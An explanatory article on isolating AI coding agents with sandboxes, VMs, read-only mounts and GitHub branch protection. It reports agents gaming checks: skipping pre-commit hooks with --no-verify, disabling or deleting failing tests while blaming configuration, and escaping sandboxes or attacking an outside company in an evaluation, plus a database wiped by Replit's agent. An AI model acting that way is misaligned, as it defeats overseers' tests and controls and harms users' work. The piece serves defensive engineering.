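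Keeping the credential outside the agent's environment doesn't remove the authority it provides. While the session runs, the agent can make any request the proxy permits, including a push that overwrites good work. The proxy does limit misuse to that session and to the requests it accepts, whereas a thief who copies a GitHub token can use it from any computer, for everything the token allows, until someone revokes it. The proxy's protection therefore depends on how narrow its rules are.

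Users can also undo the separation by putting their own GitHub token in the environment's settings. The token enters the virtual machine unchanged, and any command there can read it. Until recently, users had little choice but to do the same with credentials for other services, because Anthropic's cloud environments had no dedicated store for secrets. Anthropic has since added network secrets, which are keys that a proxy attaches to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Adding one also lets the environment's sessions contact the hosts listed for that key, even if the network settings would otherwise block them.

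A company that runs the sessions on its own infrastructure has to provide the isolation and the git credentials itself. Anthropic describes two ways to keep credentials outside the agent's environment. The first is to give the agent a special tool, such as an MCP server, that passes each request to an outside service, which adds the credential. The second is to send ordinary traffic through a proxy that adds the credential. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted connections to do this, so the team must install a certificate in the agent's environment that makes programs there trust the proxy. The proxy works with any web service without a custom tool, but the team has to manage the certificates.

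### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Code's sandbox can ask the user to approve an exception, and most of its users are developers who can read a shell command. Anthropic didn't expect the office workers who use Cowork to be able to read one. It concluded that when people can't judge an exception, the boundary should be absolute and always on.

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. For each session, the virtual machine received a limited token that Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's own login. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms worked from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would have kept working even if the agent had gained full control of the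 virtual machine.

In this version, the agent ran as an ordinary Linux user, and no component had the authority to let its commands run on the host. Claude Code, by contrast, has a privileged process that can let a command run outside the sandbox.

Under this design, the agent couldn't respond to the user if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the machine and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still talk to the user and help diagnose the fault. Anthropic found the same benefit in another system for running agents. Once the harness was outside the container, it could treat a container crash as a failed tool call and start a new container.

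Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine. The servers were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some had to communicate with programs on the host anyway.

Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts executed code's access to files and the network. But in the later design, as Anthropic describes it, the agent's own file edits and web fetches also run on the host, where the application's permission system controls them. That control depends on Anthropic's own code, which has proved less dependable in its products than established components such as hypervisors. The gain in reliability may justify the change, but the later version no longer has a single boundary around everything the agent does.

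Anthropic is replacing this local design on some plans. It says the design still applies to existing desktop deployments, but on the Pro and Max plans it applies only to tasks that users started on the device before October 6, 2026.

The designs differ in who can grant the agent more access:

| Design | Who can grant more access |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | A process outside the sandbox, usually after the user or a classifier approves |
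| Development container | The developer, by changing the container or running the agent outside it |
| Claude Code on the web | Whoever can edit the environment's settings |
| Cowork, first version | No component during a task, though the user chooses the folder and can add connectors |
| Cowork, later local version | No component for code in the virtual machine; the application's permission system for file edits and web fetches |

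Without exceptions, an agent that needs a file outside the chosen folder has to stop until the user mounts another folder. This would probably frustrate a developer several times a day, but someone who asks Cowork to tidy a folder of invoices may never notice it.

### Whether a container is enough

In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) argues for virtual machines over containers. Winninger assumes that any defence based on prompts can fail, so wants isolation that no instruction to the model can grant or revoke. Attackers can escape carelessly configured containers, and even Podman, a container tool that can run without administrator rights, has had known vulnerabilities.

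Winninger's system runs the agent in a virtual machine and uses containers only for work that needs a graphics card, because giving a virtual machine access to the card is too cumbersome. gVisor wasn't a good substitute because its support for graphics cards is experimental. The agent works on a copy of the repository and cannot write to the original. The developer fetches the agent's branches and decides which to merge.

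The system is a prototype, and Winninger did not test its isolation. The paper's experiment measured how well a small model could find backdoors in a program. The case for virtual machines therefore rests on others' research into container vulnerabilities and on the general point that a shared kernel gives an attacker more to exploit.

A container is probably enough protection against honest mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder or confuses a production database with a test copy isn't trying to exploit the kernel. If the folder isn't mounted and the database password isn't available, a container prevents these mistakes as well as a virtual machine would. Neither prevents mistakes inside a writable project folder. Anthropic similarly notes that not every deployment needs maximum security, and that a developer's laptop has different requirements from a service that processes many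 customers' data.

The choice between a container and a virtual machine depends on whether anything inside is likely to try to escape. A malicious package might, and so might an agent that follows hostile instructions. An overeager agent might too, since Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox merely to complete a task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that isolation failed on a large scale in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation, where agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated and attacked an outside company. A container is reasonable for supervised work on familiar code. The case for a virtual machine is much stronger when a capable agent works unattended or runs code from strangers.

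A developer can also run a process sandbox inside a container, but the sandbox may be weaker there. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* explains that it needs privileges and kernel features that a container may not provide. Claude Code's sandbox has reduced capabilities in containers, and users have to turn on the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting if the container lacks special privileges. Some agents' sandboxes can silently fall back to running commands without restrictions. NVIDIA therefore treats the container as the minimum protection and the sandbox as an addition.

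NVIDIA also warns that a process sandbox in a container doesn't hide environment variables, where many projects keep passwords and keys. It suggests a hook that blocks commands mentioning the names of secret variables. The hook won't catch a script that reads a secret variable if the command running the script doesn't name it. Keeping the secret outside the container and having a proxy add it to requests avoids this problem.

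## Read-only files and mounts

Even inside a container or virtual machine, an agent can normally change any file in the project folder. A read-only mount can protect part of that folder, such as the tests, and leave the rest writable.

### How the kernel refuses a write

Mounting attaches a directory to a place in the file system. On Linux, a bind mount attaches an existing directory again without copying its files, and the new attachment can be read-only while the original stays writable. This bubblewrap command runs the tests of Ana's project with the source writable and the tests directory read-only:

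```bash
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev \
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/tests /home/ana/shop/tests \
      --unshare-net -- npm test
```

Bubblewrap applies the mounts in order, so the third makes the tests read-only again after the second has made the whole project writable. If the last two were swapped, the project's mount would cover the tests' mount and leave the tests writable.

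When a program asks to write to a file, the kernel checks the mount that the file's path belongs to. If the mount is read-only, the request fails, and the agent receives an error like this:

```text
bash: tests/login.test.js: Read-only file system
```

The kernel also blocks attempts to delete or rename the file or to change its permissions. Ordinary file permissions would protect the file less, because the agent's commands run under Ana's account and a file's owner can change its permissions. Ana can still edit the tests in her own editor, since the read-only mount exists only inside the sandbox.

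On macOS, a write-deny rule in the Seatbelt profile does the same job:

```scheme
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop/tests"))
```

The second line takes precedence because it comes later. On macOS, the error is `Operation not permitted`. A test in the Codex source code checks for the same message after an attempt to overwrite a protected file.

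Seatbelt can protect a path where no file exists yet, but a mount requires an existing path. On Linux, Claude Code therefore creates an empty read-only placeholder at such a path while a command runs. If someone kills the session before Claude Code removes the placeholders, they remain and block later attempts to save settings at those paths. Anthropic tells users to run `claude doctor` to find leftover placeholders.

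### Protecting the tests directory

In Claude Code, a team can put these settings in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(/tests/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyWrite": ["./tests"]
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent's change to the login code makes `tests/login.test.js` fail, and the agent decides to change the test instead of fixing the code. It first tries the built-in editing tool, which runs in Claude Code's own process, outside the sandbox. The read-only mount doesn't affect this tool, but the `Edit` rule blocks the call.

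The agent then tries to change the file with `sed`. Claude Code recognises that `sed` writes to files, so the `Edit` rule blocks this command too. If Claude Code didn't recognise the command, the command would start, but the kernel would refuse the write.

Finally, the agent runs the test suite with an option that replaces the stored expected results with the program's current output. The command doesn't name any file in the tests directory, so the `Edit` rule has nothing to match. The test runner starts a child process that inherits the read-only mount, so its attempt to save the new results fails.

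The `denyWrite` entry is redundant here because, as Anthropic explains, Claude Code adds `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox's limits. The `Edit` rule is needed because the editing tool could still change the tests if only `denyWrite` were set.

Codex runs its built-in file operations inside the sandbox, so a single rule covers both routes. A user can write it as a permission profile, a feature that is still in beta:

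```toml
default_permissions = "tests-locked"

[permissions.tests-locked]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.tests-locked.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"tests" = "read"
```

The profile starts from Codex's standard rules for a writable project, but its narrower rule for `tests` overrides them. OpenAI warns that profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the default profile, which leaves the tests writable.

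A third option is to run the whole agent in a container and mount the tests read-only there. For Docker, this takes one more line after the one that mounts the project:

```bash
-v /home/ana/shop/tests:/workspace/tests:ro
```

The mount then applies to the editing tool too. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a research preview, does this without a container by putting the whole Claude Code process in the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code needs write access to its configuration folder to run in the sandbox. That folder also holds settings files that the agent shouldn't change, so Anthropic advises users to deny writes to those files individually.

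With any of these options, the error message doesn't explain why the directory is read-only, so the instruction file should also state the rule and tell the agent to report any test it believes is wrong.

A read-only directory also makes `git checkout` and `git merge` fail with the message `unable to unlink old` when they need to replace a protected file. So the agent can't switch to a branch with different tests or merge a colleague's changes to them. Ana has to run these commands herself in another terminal.

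### Files that need more protection than others

The rule about the tests is stored in `.claude/settings.json`, which also needs protection from the agent. Anthropic notes that a command with access to Claude Code's configuration could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that runs outside the sandbox.

Git can also run hooks stored in `.git/hooks` and programs named in its configuration file. Editor settings, such as those in `.vscode`, can determine which programs the editor starts. If an agent changed one of these files, the change could cause a program to run later from Ana's terminal or editor with her full access.

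Ana can review the agent's source code before she runs it, but changes inside `.git` are much easier to miss, because git doesn't track that folder or show its contents in diffs or pull requests.

The products protect different sets of files from sandboxed commands. The table is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, Zed's *Sandboxing* and Anthropic's documentation.

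| | Protected git data | Other protected files in the project | Does this block commits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | All of `.git` | `.codex` and `.agents` | Yes |
| Zed | All of `.git` | None | Yes |
| Cursor | Hooks, configuration and one attributes file | `.vscode`, workspace files, `.cursorignore`, and JSON files in `.cursor` and `.claude` | No |
| Claude Code | Hooks and configuration | `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.mcp.json`, shell startup files, and Claude Code's settings, skills, agents and commands | No |

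Cursor's list covers `sandbox.json`, the file that sets the sandbox's limits. But Cursor lets the agent write to its `rules`, `skills` and `agents` folders, so a command can change instructions that the agent will read in later sessions. Claude Code blocks writes to its equivalent folders for skills and agents. Cursor's choice makes it easier for the agent to maintain its own instructions, at the risk that a prompt injection in one session affects later ones.

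Users can't exempt individual files from Claude Code's list. They can only turn off the sandbox's file restrictions altogether, and a project's own settings can't do that. Codex is more flexible, since a profile can explicitly make `.codex` writable. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile instead of starting from scratch, so that the standard protections carry over.

Claude Code has a separate and longer list for its editing tools, which the sandbox doesn't cover. It includes the whole `.git` folder and the configuration files of several package managers and git hook tools. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states what happens when the agent tries to edit one of these files:

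| Permission mode | Edit to a protected file |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | A classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Claude Code allows it |

An allow rule in the settings doesn't change these outcomes. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the editing tool can therefore change a git hook that a sandboxed command can't. A deny rule for the hooks folder prevents this, because Claude Code applies deny rules in every mode.

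### What is lost when `.git` is read-only

Git records a commit by writing to `.git`, where it stores the new versions of files, the list of files for the next commit and the position of each branch. Under Codex's and Zed's default protections, a sandboxed agent can read the history and compare versions, but it can't stage files, commit or create a branch.

In Zed, the agent can commit only if the user approves running git outside the sandbox. Even approval to write anywhere on the disk leaves git data read-only. A commit triggers the project's git hooks. If a hook runs the tests, approving a commit lets the agent's new code run with the user's full access, which is much more than a commit needs.

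In *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user says the restriction can push people towards running git by hand, approving the same request repeatedly or granting broader permissions than they want. The user built a small MCP server that lets Codex check a repository's status, view limited summaries of changes, prepare branches and commit named files, but not contact a remote server. This is much narrower than general access to `.git`, but Codex's sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers, so the user is relying on the server's own code to enforce those limits.

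Cursor and Claude Code avoid the problem by protecting only selected files in `.git`. Their agents can save work in small commits, which makes a bad edit easier to undo. But the agents can also delete a branch or rewrite local history by mistake, and the protection works only if the list of dangerous files is complete. The macOS rules for Cursor that Haugland published in February 2026 covered git's hooks and configuration, and Cursor has since added an attributes file to the list.

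Protecting all of `.git` makes sense for someone who personally reviews and commits each change. For long unattended tasks, the narrower protection is more practical, preferably on a separate copy of the repository so that a damaged history is easy to replace.

Git worktrees, which are separate working folders that share one repository, complicate both approaches because the shared `.git` folder lies outside the agent's working folder. Codex finds the shared folder and makes it read-only too. Claude Code lets commands write to the shared folder so that commits work, but still protects the hooks and configuration inside.

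### Mount modes and links

A mount can also allow some kinds of changes and not others. Anthropic offers three modes for the folders that Claude Cowork can use:

- Read-only lets the agent consult files without changing them.
- Read-write lets it create, change and delete files.
- Read-write without delete lets it create and change files but not remove them.

The third mode suits a task such as sorting a year of invoices, where a deleted original might be impossible to recover. It protects against less than its name may suggest, because the agent can still replace a file's contents with something useless. It would also protect tests poorly, because the agent could weaken existing ones as well as add new ones.

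Companies can also restrict which folders their employees may mount in Cowork. A symbolic link inside an approved folder can point to a file elsewhere, so a program that checks only the link's own path may approve access to a file outside the folder. Anthropic's rule is to follow every link to its real location before checking whether that location is allowed.

Write-deny rules have the opposite problem, since a protected file may be reachable by a second path. Some developers keep their Claude Code settings in a folder with other configuration files and put a link at the usual location. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to both the link's path and the real folder.

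### What a read-only mount can't protect

An agent can still read passwords and keys on a read-only mount. Cursor's default settings, for instance, leave the `~/.ssh` folder readable. Hiding a file requires a separate rule, such as `deny` in a Codex profile, which blocks both reading and writing.

Claude Code can also mask a secret by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder, which the sandbox's proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. On macOS, masking works for environment variables but not for files, so Claude Code blocks access to those files instead.

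An agent can also pass read-only tests by writing code that handles only the exact cases they contain. The settings that decide which tests run are often outside the tests directory, in a file that the agent may have good reason to edit. A team can make a dedicated test configuration file read-only too, but it can't lock the source code, so someone still has to review how the agent made the tests pass.

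The mount also blocks edits that the team wants. A new feature usually needs new tests, and a deliberate change in behaviour makes some old tests wrong. An agent that can't add or edit tests has to leave that work to a person.

A team can reduce this drawback by locking only the tests that define what the program must do and letting the agent add others in a separate folder. In Codex, a profile can make `tests` read-only and a folder inside it writable, because the more specific rule takes precedence. In Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a write denial always overrides a write permission, so a team using it has to keep the new tests outside the locked directory or list each locked subfolder separately.

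## Branch protection and checks on the server

A read-only tests directory stops an agent from weakening the tests, but the agent can still commit code that fails them. Many projects try to prevent such commits with a git hook on the developer's machine. Git lets anyone skip that hook, so a team that needs to enforce the rule has to repeat the check on the git server.

### The pre-commit hook

Git normally looks for a pre-commit hook at `.git/hooks/pre-commit`. The simplest useful one for Ana's project has two lines:

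```bash
#!/bin/sh
npm test
```

Git runs the script before it asks for the commit message. If a test fails, the script ends with a non-zero exit code, and git doesn't record the commit.

Git's manual documents the `--no-verify` option for skipping the hook. GitHub Desktop also lets users bypass a failed hook with a "Commit anyway" button, and warns them that the team may rely on the check.

The hook can also be missing. Git doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a repository, so each developer has to install them. Some agents don't commit on the developer's machine at all. Liam's *Forcing Claude Code to Reliably Pass Lint with Lefthook* explains that a version of Claude Code for GitHub Actions creates commits through GitHub's API, so the local hook never runs. A pre-commit hook is therefore a convention that helps forgetful developers catch mistakes, but it doesn't control an agent trying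 to finish its task.

### Two reports of skipped checks

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to stop AI agents from bypassing pre-commit hooks* cites issue 40117 in Anthropic's public issue tracker. The issue describes Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, skipping a project's checks in six consecutive commits, even though both the CLAUDE.md file and explicit deny rules prohibited this. Anthropic closed the issue as "not planned".

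It is surprising that the deny rules didn't stop the agent, because Claude Code applies them whatever the model decides. The Handbook doesn't quote the rules involved, but they probably matched some forms of the command and missed others. It acknowledges that its own recommended rules have this gap, and it notes that the agent in the report also avoided the checks without using the flag. A single report can't show how often this happens.

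The Handbook recommends a pre-execution hook that looks anywhere in the command for the flag that skips checks. For machines with several different agents, it suggests a small wrapper that runs in place of git and refuses the flag from any program. The wrapper refuses it even when a developer has a legitimate reason to skip a check. As a backstop, the Handbook recommends running the same checks again on the server, where the flag has no effect.

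Chris Richardson, a software architect, described a similar experience in 2025. Richardson had Claude Code work through a list of tasks, writing tests and code for each, then committing the result. The agent often tried to commit code with failing tests, saying that the failures came from configuration problems or didn't affect the core of the program. Sometimes it disabled or deleted the tests. Richardson added a pre-commit hook that ran every test and rejected any commit with disabled tests, but Claude Code regularly skipped the hook with `--no-verify`.

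Richardson then used the deny rule `Bash(git commit:*)` to block the agent from running `git commit`, and wrote a small MCP server with a tool for making commits. Claude Code typically tries `git commit` first, then switches to the tool when refused. When the pre-commit hook fails, the agent tries to fix the tests. Richardson had not seen it delete the hook or any test code since the change.

A ban on the whole command is easier to get right than a ban on one option, and the agent still has an approved way to commit. But the ban is a line in a settings file on one developer's machine. Richardson's account also covers only one person's work, with models that are more than a year old.

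### From a push to a merge

Suppose the agent has fixed the login bug, skipped the hook and run `git push origin main`. An administrator has protected the main branch with the settings in GitHub's *About protected branches*. GitHub compares the push with those settings and rejects it. For a failing check, GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* gives this example of the error:

```text
remote: error: Required status check "ci-build" is failing
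```

The main branch stays as it was, and the commits remain on Ana's machine.

Next, the agent pushes its work to a new branch, `fix-login`, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another. The pull request has a page where people can inspect and discuss the changes.

The pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the checks that a server runs on each proposed change. GitHub Actions takes its instructions from a workflow file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder. A short one could look like this:

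```yaml
name: ci
on: pull_request
jobs:
  ci-build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
```

GitHub starts a new virtual machine, downloads the proposed code, installs its packages and runs the tests. It reports the result under the name `ci-build`. The administrator has made `ci-build` a required check, so nobody can merge the pull request until that check passes on the latest commit.

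By default, a pull request's branch must also include the latest changes from main, since two changes that each pass alone may fail together. In a busy repository, every merge then leaves the other pull requests out of date, so teams can use a merge queue, which tests each pull request together with the latest main branch and the requests ahead of it.

The administrator can also require a certain number of approvals from people with write access. If the agent pushes more commits after one of Ana's colleagues has read and approved the changes, the approval may cover code that nobody has read. GitHub has two optional settings to prevent this. One dismisses old approvals when the changes differ from what the reviewer saw, and the other requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it.

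Once every condition is met, someone with write access merges the pull request, or GitHub merges it automatically if the team has allowed that.

The example rules about failing checks and pushing to main need separate settings. If the administrator requires only the check, anyone with write access can push commits straight to main once those commits have passed the check on another branch. Requiring a pull request prevents that. A developer can still merge an approved pull request locally and push the result, which is harmless because the code has met the same conditions. GitHub can keep broken code out of main, but it can't stop the agent from committing that code on its own branch.

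### Required checks that never run

A required check can fail open or fail closed, depending on why it didn't run:

| What happens to the required check | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|
| The tests fail | GitHub blocks it |
| GitHub skips the whole workflow, for example because no relevant file changed | GitHub blocks it, because the check stays pending |
| A condition in the workflow skips the job | GitHub allows it, because a skipped job counts as a success |
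| GitHub skips the job because an earlier job failed | GitHub may allow it |

The last case is the most dangerous because a failure early in the workflow can make the required check pass. GitHub advises making such a job always run, even after an earlier failure. It also warns against using the same job name in two workflows, which makes the results ambiguous. A team can test its setup by opening a pull request that should fail and confirming that GitHub refuses to merge it.

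### Rulesets, force pushes and exemptions

GitHub has two systems for protecting branches. With the older one, branch protection, only one rule applies to a branch at a time, and it can be hard to tell which. With the newer one, rulesets, several can apply at once, and the strictest requirement holds. GitHub's *About rulesets* gives the example of a pull request that needs three approvals because one rule requires two and another requires three. Anyone who can read the repository can view its active rulesets, but viewing branch protection settings requires administrator access. Neither system is available for private repositories on GitHub's free plans.

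Both systems block force pushes by default. A force push replaces a branch's history with the sender's version instead of just adding commits to it. This can remove commits that colleagues have built on, or point the branch at code that nobody approved. The block covers only the branches named in the rule, so an agent could still overwrite a colleague's unprotected feature branch.

Branch protection exempts administrators by default, unless the setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" is turned on. A ruleset exempts only the people, teams and apps on its bypass list. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* describes an exemption for pull requests only. Someone with this exemption must still open a pull request but can merge it despite a failed rule, which leaves a record of the decision. This is useful for an urgent repair when the checks are broken.

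Ending administrators' exemption from branch protection rules guards against their accidental pushes, but it can't stop an administrator who decides to edit or delete the rules first.

### When the rules bind the agent

An agent on Ana's laptop normally uses Ana's credentials. If Ana is an administrator and the repository uses the default settings for branch protection, the agent's push to main succeeds. The agent therefore needs an identity that can write to the repository but has no administrative rights and isn't on any bypass list. It must also have no access to Ana's token.

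By default, anyone with write access can set the state of any status check, including a required one. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains how to name the app that must report a required check's result. GitHub then refuses to merge if the status comes from anywhere else.

The agent can also propose changes to the workflow file and the tests, so a pull request may alter the checks that are supposed to judge it. A team can require a particular person's approval for those files by listing them in a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

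```text
/.github/        @ana @ben
/tests/          @ana @ben
/package.json    @ana @ben
```

The third line covers the file that defines what `npm test` runs. An administrator must also turn on required review from code owners, because the list alone only triggers a review request. Approval from either Ana or Ben is enough.

GitHub's *About code owners* explains that GitHub uses the version of the list on the branch that will receive the changes, so a pull request can't remove the owners whose approval it needs. It could remove them for later pull requests, which is why the list itself needs an owner. Here `CODEOWNERS` is in the `.github` folder, so the first line covers it. Mistakes in the list fail open, because GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named person lacks write access. GitHub does show syntax errors to anyone who opens the file.

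A push ruleset is stricter because it can reject every push that changes a given path, on any branch, unless the sender is on the bypass list. It works for private and internal repositories on paid team plans. Using one on the tests directory would also block the team's own new tests, so it is better suited to files that rarely change.

The agent must not be able to approve its own work. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if the agent works under a developer's account, somebody else has to approve its pull requests. If the agent has a separate account, the developer can approve the code they asked it to write. That suits someone who works alone, but on a team it means no second person has to review the code. In either case, an agent that can use a reviewer's credentials can approve the pull request itself, so those credentials have to stay outside its environment.

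### GitHub's own cloud agent

GitHub builds several of these conditions into Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers and delivers pull requests. The agent can push to only one branch, either the branch of an existing pull request where someone mentioned the agent or a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. It can't run `git push` itself and has to use a simpler push operation that GitHub provides. The repository's branch rules and required checks also apply to it.

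The agent opens its pull requests as drafts. It can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them. The person who asked for the work can't approve it either, so if a rule requires one approval, it must come from someone else. For scheduled tasks, GitHub applies this restriction to whoever set up the schedule.

Only people with write access can start the agent, and GitHub doesn't show it comments from anyone else. This reduces the risk of prompt injection in public repositories, where strangers can comment. Each commit names the agent as its author and the requester as co-author, and links to a log of the session.

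By default, GitHub Actions doesn't run on the agent's pull requests until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. Workflows may have access to secrets or permission to change the repository, and they run code the agent has just written. GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* tells reviewers to pay particular attention to changes in the workflows folder. A team can turn off this approval step to get test results sooner, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain those privileges.

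In its guidance for large companies, GitHub calls these protections a baseline and says they are "not sufficient on their own". It recommends adding code owners, rulesets that require independent review, and tokens with the fewest possible permissions. It also recommends requiring human review for changes to instruction files such as AGENTS.md, since one edit can affect many later sessions. GitHub advises against exempting agents from any check that applies to people.

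These restrictions apply to only one product, so a team that also runs Claude Code or Codex on its developers' laptops has to recreate them with separate accounts and rulesets.

### Damage before the merge

Branch protection would not have stopped Replit's agent from wiping Jason Lemkin's database, because the agent did so without merging anything. The server can't restore a file that an agent deleted before anyone committed it, or recall a credential that the agent sent to another host. An agent can also commit a credential and push it to an unprotected branch before anyone reviews the work. The team then has to replace the credential, even if it rejects the pull request.

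A required check also covers only what the team has written tests for. An agent can pass every test and still introduce a security flaw or make the program harder to maintain. Rulesets can add requirements, such as that a security scan find no serious problems. A newer rule, still in preview, blocks a pull request if test coverage falls too far. This would catch some deleted tests, but an agent could keep coverage high with tests that run the code but check nothing useful.

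In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents didn't reject such work outright, but they wanted evidence beyond passing CI, a limited scope, an explanation grounded in the project, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them.

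### When reviewers can't keep up

Agents can write pull requests faster than people can read them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million a month in June 2026. The paper also reviews 50 articles, policies and product announcements about how teams are responding. The problem named most often was a shortage of review capacity, which came up in 35 of the 50.

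The most detailed evidence comes from one software company that set out to double its output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the way the company reviewed code changed:

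| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically. By the end, almost a third of pull requests had no human review, so the company evidently didn't require one for every merge.

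Requiring an approval for each one would have raised that 68% without necessarily improving the reviews, because GitHub counts approvals but can't check whether the reviewer read the code. The typical reviewer at this company commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Stricter approval rules might simply have produced more approvals without comments.

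He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse and would miss defects that nobody had noticed. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in volume.

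Weaker evidence points the same way. Treude and Baltes cite a study of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics. The median time in review was 441.5% higher in periods of high AI use than in periods of low use, and the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3% higher. Treude and Baltes caution that such counts can mislead as developers start to review code inside their conversations with an agent, which leaves no trace on the pull request.

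In public repositories, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to be reviewed, but that the gap was narrowing. Agents' pull requests also had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month of the study. At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for author, month and size. The public figures weren't adjusted this way, so they may partly reflect agents doing smaller or simpler jobs. A quick merge also doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code carefully.

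Some projects have responded by limiting who may submit work. The terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for, and the web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers. OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code at all. GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests or cap the number of open ones from people without write access. These limits protect reviewers from pull requests by strangers' agents, but they don't help a company whose own developers submit too many.

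Automated review keeps up with the volume of code changes, and a team can make it a required check, but it is as fallible as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

A team can instead require human review only for the changes that need it most. A ruleset can require approval from a particular team when a pull request changes certain files, and leave other changes to the automated checks. Ana's team might require human approval for changes to workflows, tests and payment code but not documentation. In 14 of the documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, the writers proposed sorting reviews by risk in some way, but none had tested whether it improves review. File paths are only a rough guide to risk, since a one-line change to an ordinary source file can do more harm than a long change to a workflow.

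## What enforcement costs in finished work and money

Restrictions also block actions that an agent needs for legitimate work. The agent then either fails or has to find another way to finish the task, which takes time and money. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds operating-system restrictions to an existing benchmark.

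### Twelve agents under three policies

The researchers tested twelve pairs of a model and a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or repairing a git repository. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. The other four models ran in Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

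Under the first policy, the agent had no restrictions and ran as root, the Linux administrator account. Under the second, it ran as an ordinary user. The third added limits on files and the network, which the researchers derived from common company restrictions and a US government catalogue of security controls.

The strict policy let the agent write to the project folder, temporary folders and a few folders the harness needed. The operating system's folders and the rest of the home directory were read-only. A proxy allowed connections to 205 domains. The researchers adapted this list from the defaults of Claude Code on the web and added no domains for particular tasks. The agent could still read any file on the machine that an ordinary user could.

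The researchers didn't tell the agents about any of this. An agent that hit a limit received only an ordinary error, such as "read-only file system" or HTTP 403, the web's code for a refused request.

### Success and cost for each pair

Every pair solved fewer tasks under the strict policy and cost more to run. In this table, the cost is for one attempt at all 89 tasks, and the last column is that cost divided by the number of tasks solved.

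| Model | Success, unrestricted | Success, strict | Cost, unrestricted | Cost, strict | Rise in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | $24.60 | $30.27 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | $123.44 | $164.23 | 57% |
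| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | $316.44 | $375.30 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 | 94% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | $30.12 | $39.40 | 72% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | $19.82 | $26.63 | 89% |
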